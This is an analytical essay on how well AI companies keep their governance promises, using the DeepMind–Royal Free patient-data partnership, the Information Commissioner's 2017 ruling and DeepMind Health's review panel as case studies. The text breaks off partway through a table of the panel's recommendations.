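# What public-sector data partnerships reveal about holding AI labs to their governance promises

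## Governance promises and how to tell whether one was kept

AI companies regularly tell the public how they will limit, check or manage their own conduct. A company may say that it will keep medical records away from its parent's advertising business, or that it will test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. A statement like this is a governance promise, whether or not the law can enforce it. A promise that no law required the company to make is also a voluntary commitment. Some companies also have an oversight body, meaning a panel, board, committee or trust whose job is to check what the company does. An oversight body is lab-created if the company set it up.

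A governance promise is easy to keep while nobody in charge wants to break it. It is harder to keep when a company has said it will never do something and its owner later wants it done. With the newest promises about AI safety, it is often too early to say who could stop the owner. But partnerships in which public hospitals gave AI companies patient records go back to 2015, and regulators, journalists and academics have since examined them closely. In those cases, one can trace a promise from when it was made to what became of it.

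### The companies and the public bodies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI research company, in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, though Google DeepMind writes on its *Our team* page that the two "joined forces". A year later Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, which became the parent of both. In 2023 DeepMind merged with Google's Brain research team to form Google DeepMind, and Hassabis told staff that the work ahead required them "to simplify the way we make decisions". A change of control occurs when a business or unit passes to a new owner, or to a new part of the same group. It matters here because the people who made a promise may no longer be the ones who decide whether to keep it.

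The hospitals in these partnerships belong to NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England's National Health Service. Each trust signs its own contracts, so a company can reach an agreement with one trust without negotiating with the whole health service. The Royal Free London, which began working with DeepMind in 2015, is one of the largest trusts.

For most of this history, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced data protection law in the United Kingdom. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions with the same role and powers, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The National Data Guardian advises on the use of health and care data in England. A 2018 act requires public bodies in the health service, and private firms that contract with them,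 to "have regard to" the Guardian's published guidance, according to a memorandum between the Guardian and the ICO. This means they must consider the guidance but don't have to follow it. The Guardian also writes to ministers, most recently in October 2026 about an NHS data platform, in *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026).

### What each side wants from the other

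*Big Data and Public-Private Partnerships in Healthcare and Research* (Ballantyne and Stewart, 2019) describes the usual justification for these partnerships, which is that the partners can do something together that each alone could do only more slowly, at greater cost, or not at all. A hospital, for example, can bring records and clinical problems to an AI company that has engineers and computing power but needs data.

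Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, examined a memorandum that DeepMind and the Royal Free signed in January 2016. The hospital's main reasons for the alliance included "Reputational gain from a strategic alliance with an unrivalled partner" and a place at the forefront of a promising technology. On their reading, DeepMind wanted a clinical test-bed, guidance on what products to build and, most of all, data for machine learning research. A hospital that has joined a partnership partly for the prestige has some reason not to quarrel with its partner in public. This matters when the hospital is also the body best placed to enforce the partner's promises.

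The interests of public and private partners do sometimes align. In 1999 a group of companies and public institutions formed the SNP Consortium to map small variations in the human genome. They sought patents to stop anyone else from patenting the results, and eventually mapped 1.25 million variations. Ballantyne and Stewart attribute the success to both sides wanting easy access to the map and neither wanting to bargain with many patent holders. Patient records are a harder case because the public expects a public agency to act openly and in the public interest, while a company must also consider shareholders, rivals and commercial secrets. People who accept a hospital using their records don't necessarily accept a company doing so.

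### Who answers for the data

British law divides responsibility for personal data between two roles. A data controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, and it carries the main legal duties. A data processor handles the data only on a controller's instructions.

The NHS guidance *Identifying controllers and processors in health and care* gives the example of a hospital trust that hires one supplier to replace its departments' separate record systems with a single electronic record. The trust decides what the records are for, what goes into them, how long to keep them and who may see them, so it is the controller. The supplier helps move the old files across and has no purposes of its own for the data, so it is the processor.

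If the supplier's security fails and records leak, the trust has to report the breach to the regulator unless a risk to patients is unlikely, and it has to tell the patients if the risk to them is high. The trust also had to check beforehand that the supplier was competent and bind it by contract. The ICO's *What does it mean if you are a controller?* says that a controller is "ultimately accountable" for its processors' compliance as well as its own. Under present law the supplier has some direct duties too, and the regulator and patients can take action against it. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied when DeepMind first received NHS records, only controllers had statutory duties, so when the ICO found in *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) that the DeepMind arrangement had broken the act, it ruled against the hospital.

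According to *PPN 020*, the government's guidance for public buyers, the public body will be the controller in most public contracts and the supplier will be the processor. So the company that makes a public promise about patient data usually does not have the main legal duty to protect it.

However, an organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing is a controller regardless of what its contract calls it, as ICO's *A guide to controllers and processors* explains. ICO's *Controllers and processors* (2022) gives the example of a bank that commissions a customer survey but lets the research company decide whom to interview and what to ask. The research company becomes a joint controller, even though the bank set the survey's purpose.

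Whether a hospital may share records without asking the patient depends on two further terms, direct care and implied consent. Direct care means preventing, investigating or treating an identified patient's illness. Implied consent is consent inferred from what a patient would reasonably expect. The Health Research Authority's glossary, *Anonymous data*, gives the example of a physiotherapist who opens a patient's record before their first appointment, after the patient has accepted the referral. The physiotherapist doesn't ask first because the patient wouldn't expect to be asked.

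In a 2013 review for the Department of Health, Fiona Caldicott, later the National Data Guardian, set out three conditions that must all be met when sharing patient information for direct care. *Exploring consensus on reasonable expectations*, a paper from a 2017 seminar, quotes them. The person sharing the information must be a regulated professional or part of that professional's direct care team, the activity must be a type of direct care, and the professional must have a legitimate relationship with the patient. For planning or research that uses information identifying patients, NHS England's *Consent to using and sharing patient information* normally requires either explicit consent or special legal support under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. A company that describes its work as "direct care" is therefore making a legal claim, which can affect whether it needs that consent or support.

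### The forms a promise can take

The same sentence can be worth very different amounts depending on where the company put it.

A governance promise is worth least when a company makes it in a press statement or an interview. Nobody can ordinarily sue a company for changing its mind after a press release. A consumer regulator may be able to act if a statement misled customers, but hospital patients are not the company's customers, and a statement about the future can be sincere when it is made and still not come true. DeepMind repeatedly assured the public that the hospital's records would "never be linked" with people's Google accounts or with other Google products or services. Powles and Hodson found little or no legal basis for this assurance in the companies' dealings with the hospital, though they said they had no reason to doubt that DeepMind meant it.

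A published policy has fixed wording, so outsiders can compare versions and employees can hold their managers to it. But the company can rewrite it, as Alphabet did in February 2025 when it removed a passage ruling out uses likely to cause harm from its public AI principles. The safety frameworks of frontier labs, the companies training the most capable general-purpose models, also began as published policies. These frameworks set out which dangers the labs test for and how they will respond.

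A memorandum of understanding can have the signatures and numbered clauses of a contract without being binding. The memorandum between the ICO and the National Data Guardian is expressly "a statement of intent" with no legally binding obligations, and the one DeepMind signed with the Royal Free in January 2016 was not binding either.

A true contract gives someone outside the company a right. A hospital can demand performance, claim damages or perhaps end the agreement. Its patients generally can't, because they are not parties, and the hospital and the company can change the terms without asking them. According to the ICO's *What needs to be included in the contract?*, data protection law also bars a processor from bringing in another processor without the controller's written authorisation. If the controller has given general authorisation in advance, the processor must still tell it about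 intended changes and give it a chance to object. A parent company that wants another of its subsidiaries to handle a hospital's data may therefore need the hospital's agreement.

A company can also put a promise in its charter, the document that sets out its purposes and who may decide what (in Britain, the articles of association). Directors have a duty to follow the charter, and shareholders can go to court over a breach, but members of the public cannot. In Britain, shareholders with three quarters of the votes can normally amend the articles. Lawyers can make a clause harder to change, which is one method of entrenchment, meaning arranging a promise so that later managers or owners cannot drop it alone. But under the Companies Act 2006, all the shareholders acting together can remove even an entrenched clause, and a parent that owns the whole of a subsidiary is its only shareholder.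 The clause is therefore poor protection against the parent unless an outsider is given a share or some separate right to object.

A statutory duty binds the company and its owner even if the hospital would waive it. A regulator can investigate and penalise a breach, and individuals can claim compensation for data protection breaches. But the regulator has to choose to act, and sometimes it accepts an undertaking, a signed promise to correct the breach, instead of imposing a fine or an order. Parliament can also change the law. Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, points out that each general practice is currently the controller of its own patients' records, and objects to a proposal to shift control from clinicians to politicians.

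### Six questions to put to each case

It is tempting to ask simply whether a company "kept its word". That turns out to be too vague to answer, because a company usually gives its word several times, in different forms, to different people. Six narrower questions work better:

1. What were the exact words, and who gave them?
2. What form did the promise take?
3. Who could see whether the company was keeping it?
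4. Who could impose a consequence if it was not?
5. What pressure came to change or drop it?
6. What was the outcome: did the company keep the promise, alter it or drop it, or did the promise lapse with the body that guarded it?

It is easy to overlook who made a promise. DeepMind gave the public assurances about Royal Free data, but Google UK Limited signed the 2015 agreement with the hospital. A body may also be able to detect a broken promise without being able to punish it, or the reverse. A review panel might read every contract but have no power beyond publishing a complaint, while a regulator with large powers might have no idea that anything is wrong. Powles and Hodson complained in 2017 that the public had "no power to find out" what the companies were doing with NHS data.

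Pressure should be classified by its source. Commercial pressure comes from revenue, competition, growth or an owner's strategy. Pressure is political when, for example, a minister threatens a company with a new law or the loss of a government contract. Public protest comes from patients, employees, campaigners or the press, and it can sink a project even when no company's profits are at stake. Public rejection helped to end care.data, a government scheme for sharing patients' records, in the years before the DeepMind deal became public. A safeguard against one kind of pressure may do nothing about another. An outside shareholder who can block a parent company's business plan, for instance, can't block an act of parliament. And if a company closes an oversight board after an outcry over its members, the closure is weak evidence about how revenue affects oversight. Real cases are often mixed,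 and the public record is sometimes too thin to determine which pressure was decisive.

A company alters a promise when it narrows the wording or adds an exception, and drops it when it withdraws the promise or acts against it. A promise lapses when nobody revokes it but the panel or board meant to oversee it no longer exists. Many kept promises never came under pressure, and these are much weaker evidence of good governance than promises a company kept against its own interests.

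An invented case shows how to apply the questions. Fernhill, a small software firm owned by a large insurer, sells a hospital trust a tool that warns nurses when a patient is likely to fall. Fernhill's chief executive writes on the company website, "Our parent company will never hold your records." The contract with the trust contains no such sentence. It lets Fernhill use the records only for fall warnings and on the trust's instructions, and bars it from bringing in another processor without the trust's written consent. Fernhill also appoints three doctors to inspect its systems and promises that they will report every year.

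Three years later the insurer decides to save money by absorbing Fernhill. The pressure is commercial, since no minister has asked for this and no patients have protested. The doctors can see it coming but can only publish. The trust can refuse to let the insurer take over the records, but its wards now rely on the warnings, so it consents on condition that the old limit on use stays in the contract. The insurer moves the records to its own servers, uses them only for fall warnings, and lets the doctors' appointments run out.

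The insurer dropped Fernhill's website promise, which nobody outside the group could enforce, but kept the limit on use, which the trust had insisted on and could enforce. The promise of a yearly report lapsed along with the panel, and after that the trust would have to check for itself whether the limit was still being followed.

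## The Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind and the regulator's ruling

In July 2015, clinicians at the Royal Free approached DeepMind, which had never provided a healthcare service, about developing software for the trust. The project targeted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to dialysis, a transplant or death. A blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, can show the first signs. In 2014, NHS England had recommended that hospitals run a standard algorithm over the results. DeepMind's app, Streams, would use this algorithm and send any alert to a clinician's phone, along with the patient's history.

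The trust and Google UK Limited signed an eight-page agreement at the end of September 2015. Powles and Hodson date it 29 September, while the Royal Free's *Request for Information* (2016), a letter to the National Data Guardian, dates it 30 September. medConfidential (2016), a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, noted that DeepMind's co-founder and head of applied AI, a role held by Mustafa Suleyman, signed for Google UK.

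On 18 November the hospital began sending records to a London data centre where Google UK had rented space for DeepMind. The records identified about 1.6 million patients and included every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010, five years of blood tests, and diagnoses ranging from diabetes to broken bones. The hospital didn't ask these patients for consent or tell them it was sending their records.

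Hardly anyone outside the partnership had checked the plan. DeepMind filled in a standard self-assessment of its computer security, which NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body, reviewed in December, after the first records had moved. The hospital began a privacy impact assessment, an analysis of the risks a project poses to the people in the data, on 8 October, after it had signed the agreement. Powles and Hodson also criticised the partners for testing the app without first going to the medical devices regulator. That criticism looks weaker now, because Powles and Hodson (2018), in *Response to DeepMind*, reported that the regulator had since told them, to their surprise, that DeepMind didn't need to register the app before testing it.

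### What the public heard and what the contract allowed

The hospital and DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016. They presented it as an app for kidney injury that used no AI, and they did not say how many records DeepMind held or how far back the records went. But Suleyman told a newspaper that the absence of AI "may change in the future", and that the company hoped to work on alerts for other conditions such as sepsis.

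The contract was much broader. It let DeepMind build "real time clinical analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support" for a range of conditions and organ systems. DeepMind could use the data to create "Patient Rescue", a trial platform for providing analytics to NHS trusts as a service. No clause restricted the use of AI. MedCity News (2016) and Silicon UK's *Agreement Gives Google DeepMind Access To Sensitive NHS Data* described other limits in the contract. An outside company had to store the data in the UK, other parts of Google's business could not use the data, and DeepMind had to delete its copy when the agreement expired in September 2017.

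The public learned all this on 29 April 2016 from the magazine *New Scientist*, which had obtained the agreement through a freedom of information request. According to KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent, the hospital at first wrongly stated that DeepMind would receive no identifiable data, and later corrected itself. A Google spokesperson told MedCity News that DeepMind had made "all this public" two months earlier and that Patient Rescue was just an old name for Streams. The spokesperson may be right about the name, but medConfidential looked for any public mention in February of bulk historical records and found none.

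The contract was broad, but Google insisted that DeepMind was only building a kidney app and would not use the contract's full scope. Nobody has produced evidence that DeepMind broke that promise. But the narrower limit existed only in public statements, so DeepMind could have started work on liver disease or heart failure without obviously breaching the contract, and patients would have had no way to find out.

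The partners also seemed to want to go further. In a non-binding memorandum signed in January 2016 and made public that June, they envisaged tools for predicting death and readmission, managing beds and deploying junior doctors. They had applied in autumn 2015 for ethical approval to use machine learning on kidney injury, and Powles and Hodson report that they obtained it that November. In a letter to the National Data Guardian dated 1 July 2016, *Request for information*, the Royal Free's medical director, Stephen Powis, said that this research still needed other approvals, had not begun, and would use anonymised or pseudonymised data. So the claim that Streams used no AI seems to have been true, but it left out the machine-learning research that the partners were already planning.

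On 10 November 2016, about halfway through the agreement's two-year term, the hospital and DeepMind replaced it with a services agreement and an information processing agreement, which would run for five years. The hospital's contract was now with DeepMind itself rather than Google UK. The new documents expressly restricted combining or disclosing the data, and DeepMind published them with few redactions. The hospital put up posters and prepared leaflets for patients. The privacy impact assessment still came after the contracts, since the hospital's own list dates it 17 November, a week later. But the promises were now firmer and easier to check. Pressure from journalists, campaigners and regulators produced this change, which did not test what DeepMind would do if keeping a promise cost it money.

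DeepMind disputed much of this history. In May 2017 its clinicians and advisers sent 47 objections to the journal that had published Powles and Hodson's paper. *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018) printed them in full, and Powles and Hodson answered them point by point. Kun, the journal's editor, rejected the ten that concerned its guidelines, such as the complaint that only 28 of 102 references came from academic publications. Many of the other 37 were differences of interpretation labelled as factual errors.

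DeepMind had the stronger case on one important point, however. Powles and Hodson had stated that no written evidence showed DeepMind would act only on the hospital's instructions. DeepMind pointed to a clause in the 2015 agreement under which it would "act in accordance with the Data Controller's instructions" and use the data only to provide the agreed services. It argued that this general restriction was stronger than a list of banned uses because it ruled out anything the hospital had not ordered. The agreement also gave the hospital a right to audit DeepMind on its premises.

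Powles and Hodson replied that they had used freedom of information law to ask the hospital for any instructions it had sent DeepMind, and that it could produce only the original agreement. If that contract was the only instruction, DeepMind was free to do whatever it allowed, which was a great deal. The clause was a legal limit, but the hospital seems to have given few instructions under it.

### Why send everyone's records?

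The hospital relied on implied consent for direct care, so it had to connect each record it sent with that patient's own care.

In their best-known objection, Powles and Hodson argued that if DeepMind was using the data only for acute kidney injury, then perhaps five sixths of patients had no direct-care connection with the project. They based this on the Royal Free's estimate that the condition affects more than one in six inpatients, and they admitted that the fraction was very uncertain. Counting only patients with the condition is also not quite right, because a patient whose blood test comes back normal has still benefited from the check, so the app could be part of the care of people who never develop it. However, the one-in-six figure is for inpatients, and the records also covered people who had made a single visit to the emergency department years before. Some had never had the blood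 test, and some had died.

The hospital gave a serious answer to the Guardian in July 2016, and DeepMind developed it in its letter to the journal. A hospital can't know in advance whether the next patient to come back with failing kidneys will be a fit 25-year-old who had appendicitis or an 80-year-old who broke a hip. When that patient arrives, the standard algorithm needs a year of earlier creatinine results for comparison, and the doctor may want to look further back for a transplant or previous episodes of kidney injury. If the app lacks that history, the patient could suffer avoidable harm. Until the patient returns, the record stays in storage and no clinician opens it. DeepMind compared this to a general practice, which keeps records on all its registered patients, including healthy ones, in commercial software.

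Powles and Hodson objected that the same reasoning would justify DeepMind holding the records of everyone in the NHS in case they one day needed Streams. They suggested that the app should fetch a patient's history only after a relevant blood test. DeepMind replied that this would not be clinically safe. Outsiders will find the clinical point hard to judge, but DeepMind's argument is fairly persuasive as a description of a working hospital system.

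But in the same July letter, Powis told the Guardian that Streams was not in use, and that the hospital had tested a prototype on 14–16 December 2015, 6–12 February 2016 and 9–11 May 2016. That is 13 days of testing in more than seven months of holding the data. Clinicians did not begin using the app for care until early 2017, so for over a year no patient could have been harmed by a record missing from it.

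The National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, objected mainly that implied consent for direct care could not justify sharing the data, because clinicians had not yet used the app for that purpose. She made this argument in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter to the Information Commissioner on 12 October. She also found that the hospital had sent DeepMind blood results from general practices, which the published agreement did not cover. She proposed to suggest that the hospital consider taking the data back and suspend its monthly updates.

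Caldicott's letter to the hospital on 16 December, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (National Data Guardian, 2016), went further on the principle. She wrote that work to develop new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will provide it. She also didn't think patients would reasonably have expected DeepMind to receive their records. Her position would apply even if every patient in the dataset had been at risk of kidney injury. However, the letter did not include the suggestion about taking the data back. Her office did not yet have statutory powers, and she had agreed that the ICO would lead.

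Powis (2016) replied six days later that the hospital had not used identifiable data to develop Streams, only to test the app in a live setting before launch, as safety rules required. Development and testing differ because engineers can build an app with invented data, as DeepMind says it did, but a hospital may need real records to check that the app shows the right result for the right patient. The Royal Free later called this a "safety-first approach" and has continued to insist on the distinction. Taylor and Wilson (2020), in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data*, corrected an article that had described the purpose as "development and testing", because the hospital maintained that the sole purpose was testing.

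The distinction does little to establish direct care, because someone whose old record helps to check a phone app isn't receiving treatment from it. It is also hard to reconcile with the July letter, in which Powis wrote that DeepMind's use of the data was "only for the direct care of patients". medConfidential (*Google DeepMind and the Royal Free*, 2017) complained to the Guardian that the partners' newer statements cast doubt on their earlier assurances, and the letters support the complaint on this point.

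Powles and Hodson ask what the rest of the records were for if DeepMind didn't use the data for development, needed only a small sample for tests, and had no live app. The most charitable explanation, that the partners were preparing for a launch they expected sooner, might account for moving the records a few weeks early, but not fourteen months early.

### The ICO's findings

The ICO began investigating in May 2016, and on 3 July 2017 Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, ruled that the hospital had breached four of the eight principles in the Data Protection Act 1998. The trade news site Digital Health and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) set out the breaches by principle.

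Principle 1 required an organisation to process data fairly and lawfully. The processing was unfair because the hospital had not told patients enough about it. It was also unlawful, because the hospital had not shown a legal condition that would let it test the app without patients' consent, and had breached its common law duty of confidence to them. Denham rejected the direct-care argument for testing, as Caldicott had for development work. In a passage quoted in MDDUS's *Hospital breached data protection rules for Google app trial*, she said that a patient who had come to the emergency department within the last five years, and had little other contact with the trust, would not expect an outside company to have access to their data to test an app, "however positive the aims" might be.

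Principle 3, on proportionality, required data to be adequate, relevant and not excessive for their purpose. In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, Denham explained that the hospital had not persuaded her that testing an app required 1.6 million records. Mishcon de Reya noted that the act didn't specify whether "excessive" referred to the amount of data about each person or to the whole collection, and that Denham had applied it to the whole. Her reading matters for AI projects generally, since a company may want only a little information about each of a very large number of people.

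The hospital breached Principle 6, on individuals' rights, because it had not told patients about the project. The act gave people a right to object to some uses of their data, but patients who did not know about the project "could not take steps to object". The hospital pointed out in May 2016 that patients could opt out, but this was after the press had exposed the transfer and about six months after it began.

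Principle 7 required adequate safeguards, including a proper contract with any processor. Denham found that the 2015 agreement did not do enough to ensure that DeepMind would handle only the minimum data and only for limited purposes. This finding supports Powles and Hodson's main complaint about the contract, despite the clause on instructions. Denham did not find that DeepMind had leaked or misused any data. She was also concerned that the hospital had not completed a privacy impact assessment before the project started.

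She asked the hospital to sign an undertaking with four terms, which the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists. The hospital had to:

1. establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials;
2. set out how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in future trials;
3. complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps to ensure transparency;
4. commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO, which could publish them.

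The hospital accepted the findings and could keep using Streams, and the data in it, while it carried out the four terms. None of them required DeepMind to do anything, including delete records. The investigation had not put off other hospitals. By the time of the ruling, Digital Health counted agreements between DeepMind and four more trusts.

### The absence of a fine

The ICO could have fined the hospital up to £500,000, and several lawyers thought it should have. Mishcon de Reya would have expected a penalty close to the maximum, given the number and sensitivity of the records. *Royal Free and the Road to Hell* (2017), published by SCL, a British society for technology law, rejects the possible excuses for not imposing a fine. The ICO could not have considered it pointless to fine a public body, because it had just fined Gloucester City Council £100,000. The project was also not so new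 that nobody could have foreseen the problem, because privacy impact assessments had been good practice for years. The undertaking only committed the hospital to do what the law already required.

Another law firm, A&O Shearman, gave a better explanation than any of these in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. It said that the ICO could impose a fine only if the breach was of a kind likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and that it was hard to see how this one met the test. No patient was known to have lost money or had their data leaked. The ICO could have argued that patients would be very distressed to find that a Google company held their medical history, but it would have had to defend that claim on appeal. Nils Hoppe, a professor of ethics and law quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Information Commissioner's Office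 (ICO) ruling on Royal Free Hospital*, saw the choice of an undertaking as consistent with a "constructive and thoughtful" approach by the regulator.

Even if the ICO was right about the law, its choice had drawbacks. An undertaking was not a statutory power, so its force depended on the hospital's cooperation and on what else the ICO might do if the hospital did not cooperate. Other companies could also see that nobody was fined for moving 1.6 million records without a valid legal basis, and that the ICO issued no order against the company that received them.

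### Why the ruling fell on the hospital

In her letter, Denham described the relationship as "one of a data controller to a data processor". The 1998 act put no duties on processors, so she could not find DeepMind in breach of it.

Both partners had reasons to prefer classifying DeepMind as a processor. The law firm Hogan Lovells, analysing the case under the data protection rules that took effect in 2018, pointed out that a controller doesn't need a separate lawful ground to pass data to its processor. If DeepMind were a controller in its own right, it would be difficult to find a lawful ground for it to hold the records at all.

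DeepMind had a reasonable case for being a processor. ICO guidance listed seven decisions that belong to a controller, including what data to collect, what to use them for and how long to keep them. A processor may decide technical matters, such as how to store the data, without becoming a controller. DeepMind argued that the hospital made all seven decisions, and wrote that the hospital's kidney specialists had told it to load five years of history.

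Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind was arguably a joint controller with the hospital. They relied on another ICO example, in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company uses its own secret expertise to decide what data to collect and how to analyse them, so it is a controller too. They argued that DeepMind likewise had expertise the hospital couldn't supervise, and that its contract was loose enough to let it create its own tools. Caldicott's panel also thought parts of the 2015 agreement looked like an arrangement between two controllers.

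The strongest evidence for their view that DeepMind was a controller may be Patient Rescue. Providing an analytics platform to NHS trusts in general is more naturally the purpose of the company that would supply it than of a single hospital. Denham's finding under Principle 7 also creates some tension within her ruling, because a contract that failed to hold DeepMind to limited purposes is weak evidence that DeepMind had no say over them. But a badly drafted contract doesn't by itself turn a processor into a controller. That depends on who actually made the decisions, and in practice the partners seem to have built only the kidney app that the hospital wanted.

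On balance, the classification was defensible, but the ICO should have given its reasons for it. According to Powles and Hodson, Denham accepted DeepMind's description of itself and gave no evidence for it. The classification was the most contested legal question in the case, and it decided whether DeepMind, a subsidiary of one of the world's largest companies, would face any regulatory finding.

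The hospital would have been in breach even if the regulator had also found DeepMind responsible as a joint controller. A&O Shearman go further and call DeepMind's involvement "a red herring", arguing that the hospital would have had most of the same problems if it had built and tested the app alone. That is right about notice, consent and the limits of direct care. It is less convincing about the contract, which the hospital would not have needed, or about patients' expectations, since Denham's example depended on an outside company having access to the data.

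The result is harder to defend in substance. Powis told the Guardian that the hospital and DeepMind had drafted the 2015 agreement together, although DeepMind later stressed that they had started from the hospital's standard form. DeepMind knew how much data it was receiving and had a large part in deciding what to tell the public. Yet the regulator could correct only the hospital, which had much less technical expertise. Parliament and the European Union had already recognized the general problem, and the rules that took effect in May 2018 gave processors direct duties. IAPP (2017), a professional association for privacy specialists, suggested that DeepMind might have shared liability if those rules had applied.

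### What DeepMind admitted

DeepMind's response on the day of the ruling, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, was more candid than corporate apologies often are. The company admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS" and of the law on patient records, and that it had not taken enough account of people's fears about a big technology firm entering healthcare. It also said it had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and neglected its accountability to patients and the public, and wrote, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

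DeepMind also acknowledged that the 2015 agreement should have been much more detailed about the project and the rules for handling data. It said it had been wrong not to publicise the work at the start and had done too little to involve patients. For each failing, it cited a change it had since made, such as publishing its NHS contracts and holding a public meeting. It also cited the panel of outside reviewers it had appointed in 2016.

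DeepMind's admission did not extend to legal fault. The company emphasised that the findings were about the Royal Free, that DeepMind had been "confined to the role" of processor, and that nobody had raised concerns about data security. It acknowledged that the ICO was not satisfied there was a legal basis for the testing, but did not say whether it should have checked for one before accepting the records.

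The apology did not end DeepMind's argument with Powles and Hodson. Its concession about the 2015 agreement was close to what they had written in March. But in a further letter to the journal after the ruling, DeepMind criticised them for concentrating on a "now-superseded" agreement and said the ICO had in part reached "completely different conclusions" from theirs. Powles and Hodson could find only one difference, over whether DeepMind was a processor.

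## DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel

In February 2016 DeepMind announced its new healthcare unit, DeepMind Health, and the panel of outside reviewers it would later cite in its apology. DeepMind created the panel itself but gave it more freedom than companies usually give people they invite to inspect them.

It is unclear whether outside pressure influenced DeepMind's decision to create the panel. In the apology, DeepMind (2017) said it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June 2016, after *New Scientist* had exposed the hospital contract. DeepMind may have announced the panel first and filled the seats later. Either way, the hospital had already sent the records, so the reviewers could only examine the transfer in retrospect.

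### Nine unpaid reviewers

Mustafa Suleyman chose all nine reviewers himself. He wrote in the panel's first annual report that he had wanted people who could be angry and critical: "We need people like that, to yell at ..." (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). They included the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge, the professor of renal medicine Donal O'Donoghue, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected as chair. According to the report, none of the reviewers had worked with Suleyman, and many had never met him.

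The reviewers worked unpaid, as a mark of independence. They signed a short pledge instead of the usual corporate non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing on this point". They could speak to the press whenever they liked and read the hospital contracts without the redactions in the public versions. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. In the first year they spent £59,315, and DeepMind agreed to cover the excess. They met four times a year and set their own agenda, and their only duty was to publish an annual report.

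But the panel could not make DeepMind do anything. If the reviewers objected to a project, they could say so publicly and hope the embarrassment would have some effect.

They also had no say over whether the panel would continue. DeepMind had assured them that its funding would be "an ongoing commitment", but the panel ended after DeepMind announced in November 2018 that the health unit would move to Google, as Research Professional News reported.

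The panel's remit covered only DeepMind Health. The reviewers had "no role in reviewing the actions of the Royal Free" and never discussed the data transfer with the hospital. Their agreement was with DeepMind Health, not Google or Alphabet, so they depended on the subsidiary to tell them what its parent intended.

### The first report

The panel published its first report on 5 July 2017, two days after the Information Commissioner ruled against the hospital. The panel had hired Peter Wainman, a technology and data lawyer at Mills & Reeve, to advise on whether DeepMind was a data controller or a data processor, whether it had broken the Data Protection Act or breached patients' confidence, and whether the redactions in its published contracts were appropriate.

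Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor. He found no evidence that it had violated its agreements with the hospital or breached confidence. He thought the company had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data, and said that combining them would have breached the contracts. This is more reassuring than the view of Powles and Hodson, who saw little in the 2015 agreement to prevent such linking. Wainman could also consider the stricter 2016 contract, which may explain some of the difference.

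The Commissioner had also classified DeepMind as a processor, so Wainman's opinion was not unusual. More surprisingly, the panel reasoned that if DeepMind was only a processor, any legal problems with using patients' records for testing were the hospital's responsibility, and wrote that "we will not comment further on them". Because the hospital was outside its remit, the panel left the most controversial thing DeepMind had done largely unexamined.

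This is hard to reconcile with the panel's standard. Huppert wrote in the foreword that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to Google, and the reviewers clearly wanted more than legal compliance. Whoever the data controller was, they could have asked whether DeepMind should have accepted so many records just to test an app, or whether it should first have checked the hospital's legal basis for sending them.

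The press briefing also exposed a gap in the panel's knowledge of DeepMind's work. According to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*, Burbidge told journalists that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. A DeepMind representative later told the reporter that Burbidge may have been "misspeaking" and that the app used no AI. Huppert's "interpretation" was that DeepMind had meant to apply AI to NHS data but stepped back when it found the data in a poor state. Asked about this, Burbidge said the panel had never talked to DeepMind about how its plans for the Royal Free had changed.

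One slip at a briefing proves little. The missing conversation is more serious because DeepMind's critics wanted to know what it had really planned, and the reviewers had the access to ask.

The panel did much better on security. It invited three firms to bid for a test of DeepMind's systems and chose First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on it. They examined the app, the interfaces it uses to exchange data with other systems, the servers, the data centre and the way DeepMind developed its software. They found two vulnerabilities in the app, eight in the interfaces and one in the servers. Ten of the 11 were low severity, one was medium, and none was high or critical.

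One of the low-severity problems was that the system stored an access token, including the user's name, on the clinician's device and did not ask for a password each time. A skilled attacker might have extracted the name, but the panel recognised that a doctor in an emergency may not have time to log in. The medium-severity problem was that too many users could alter some server files. DeepMind Health answered in *Independent Reviewers*, its point-by-point reply to the report, that only someone already logged in to the server could change them, and that it tightly controlled those logins.

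First Base reviewed only the systems that DeepMind fully controlled, and evidence that the records were secure couldn't show whether DeepMind should have had them. Still, the review gave the public independent evidence that DeepMind was storing the records competently, and only someone with the panel's access and budget could have commissioned that review.

### What DeepMind did with the recommendations

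The panel's recommendations ranged from contracts to infection control. The table lists six that DeepMind answered in 2017 and what had happened with each by the second report in June 2018.

| What the panel asked for in 2017 | DeepMind's reply | Position in June 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish all future public-sector contracts with few redactions | Promised this for all NHS contracts | Had published a further contract, with Yeovil hospital |
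| Deal with the security vulnerabilities | Promised to address each one | Some fixes finished, others still planned |
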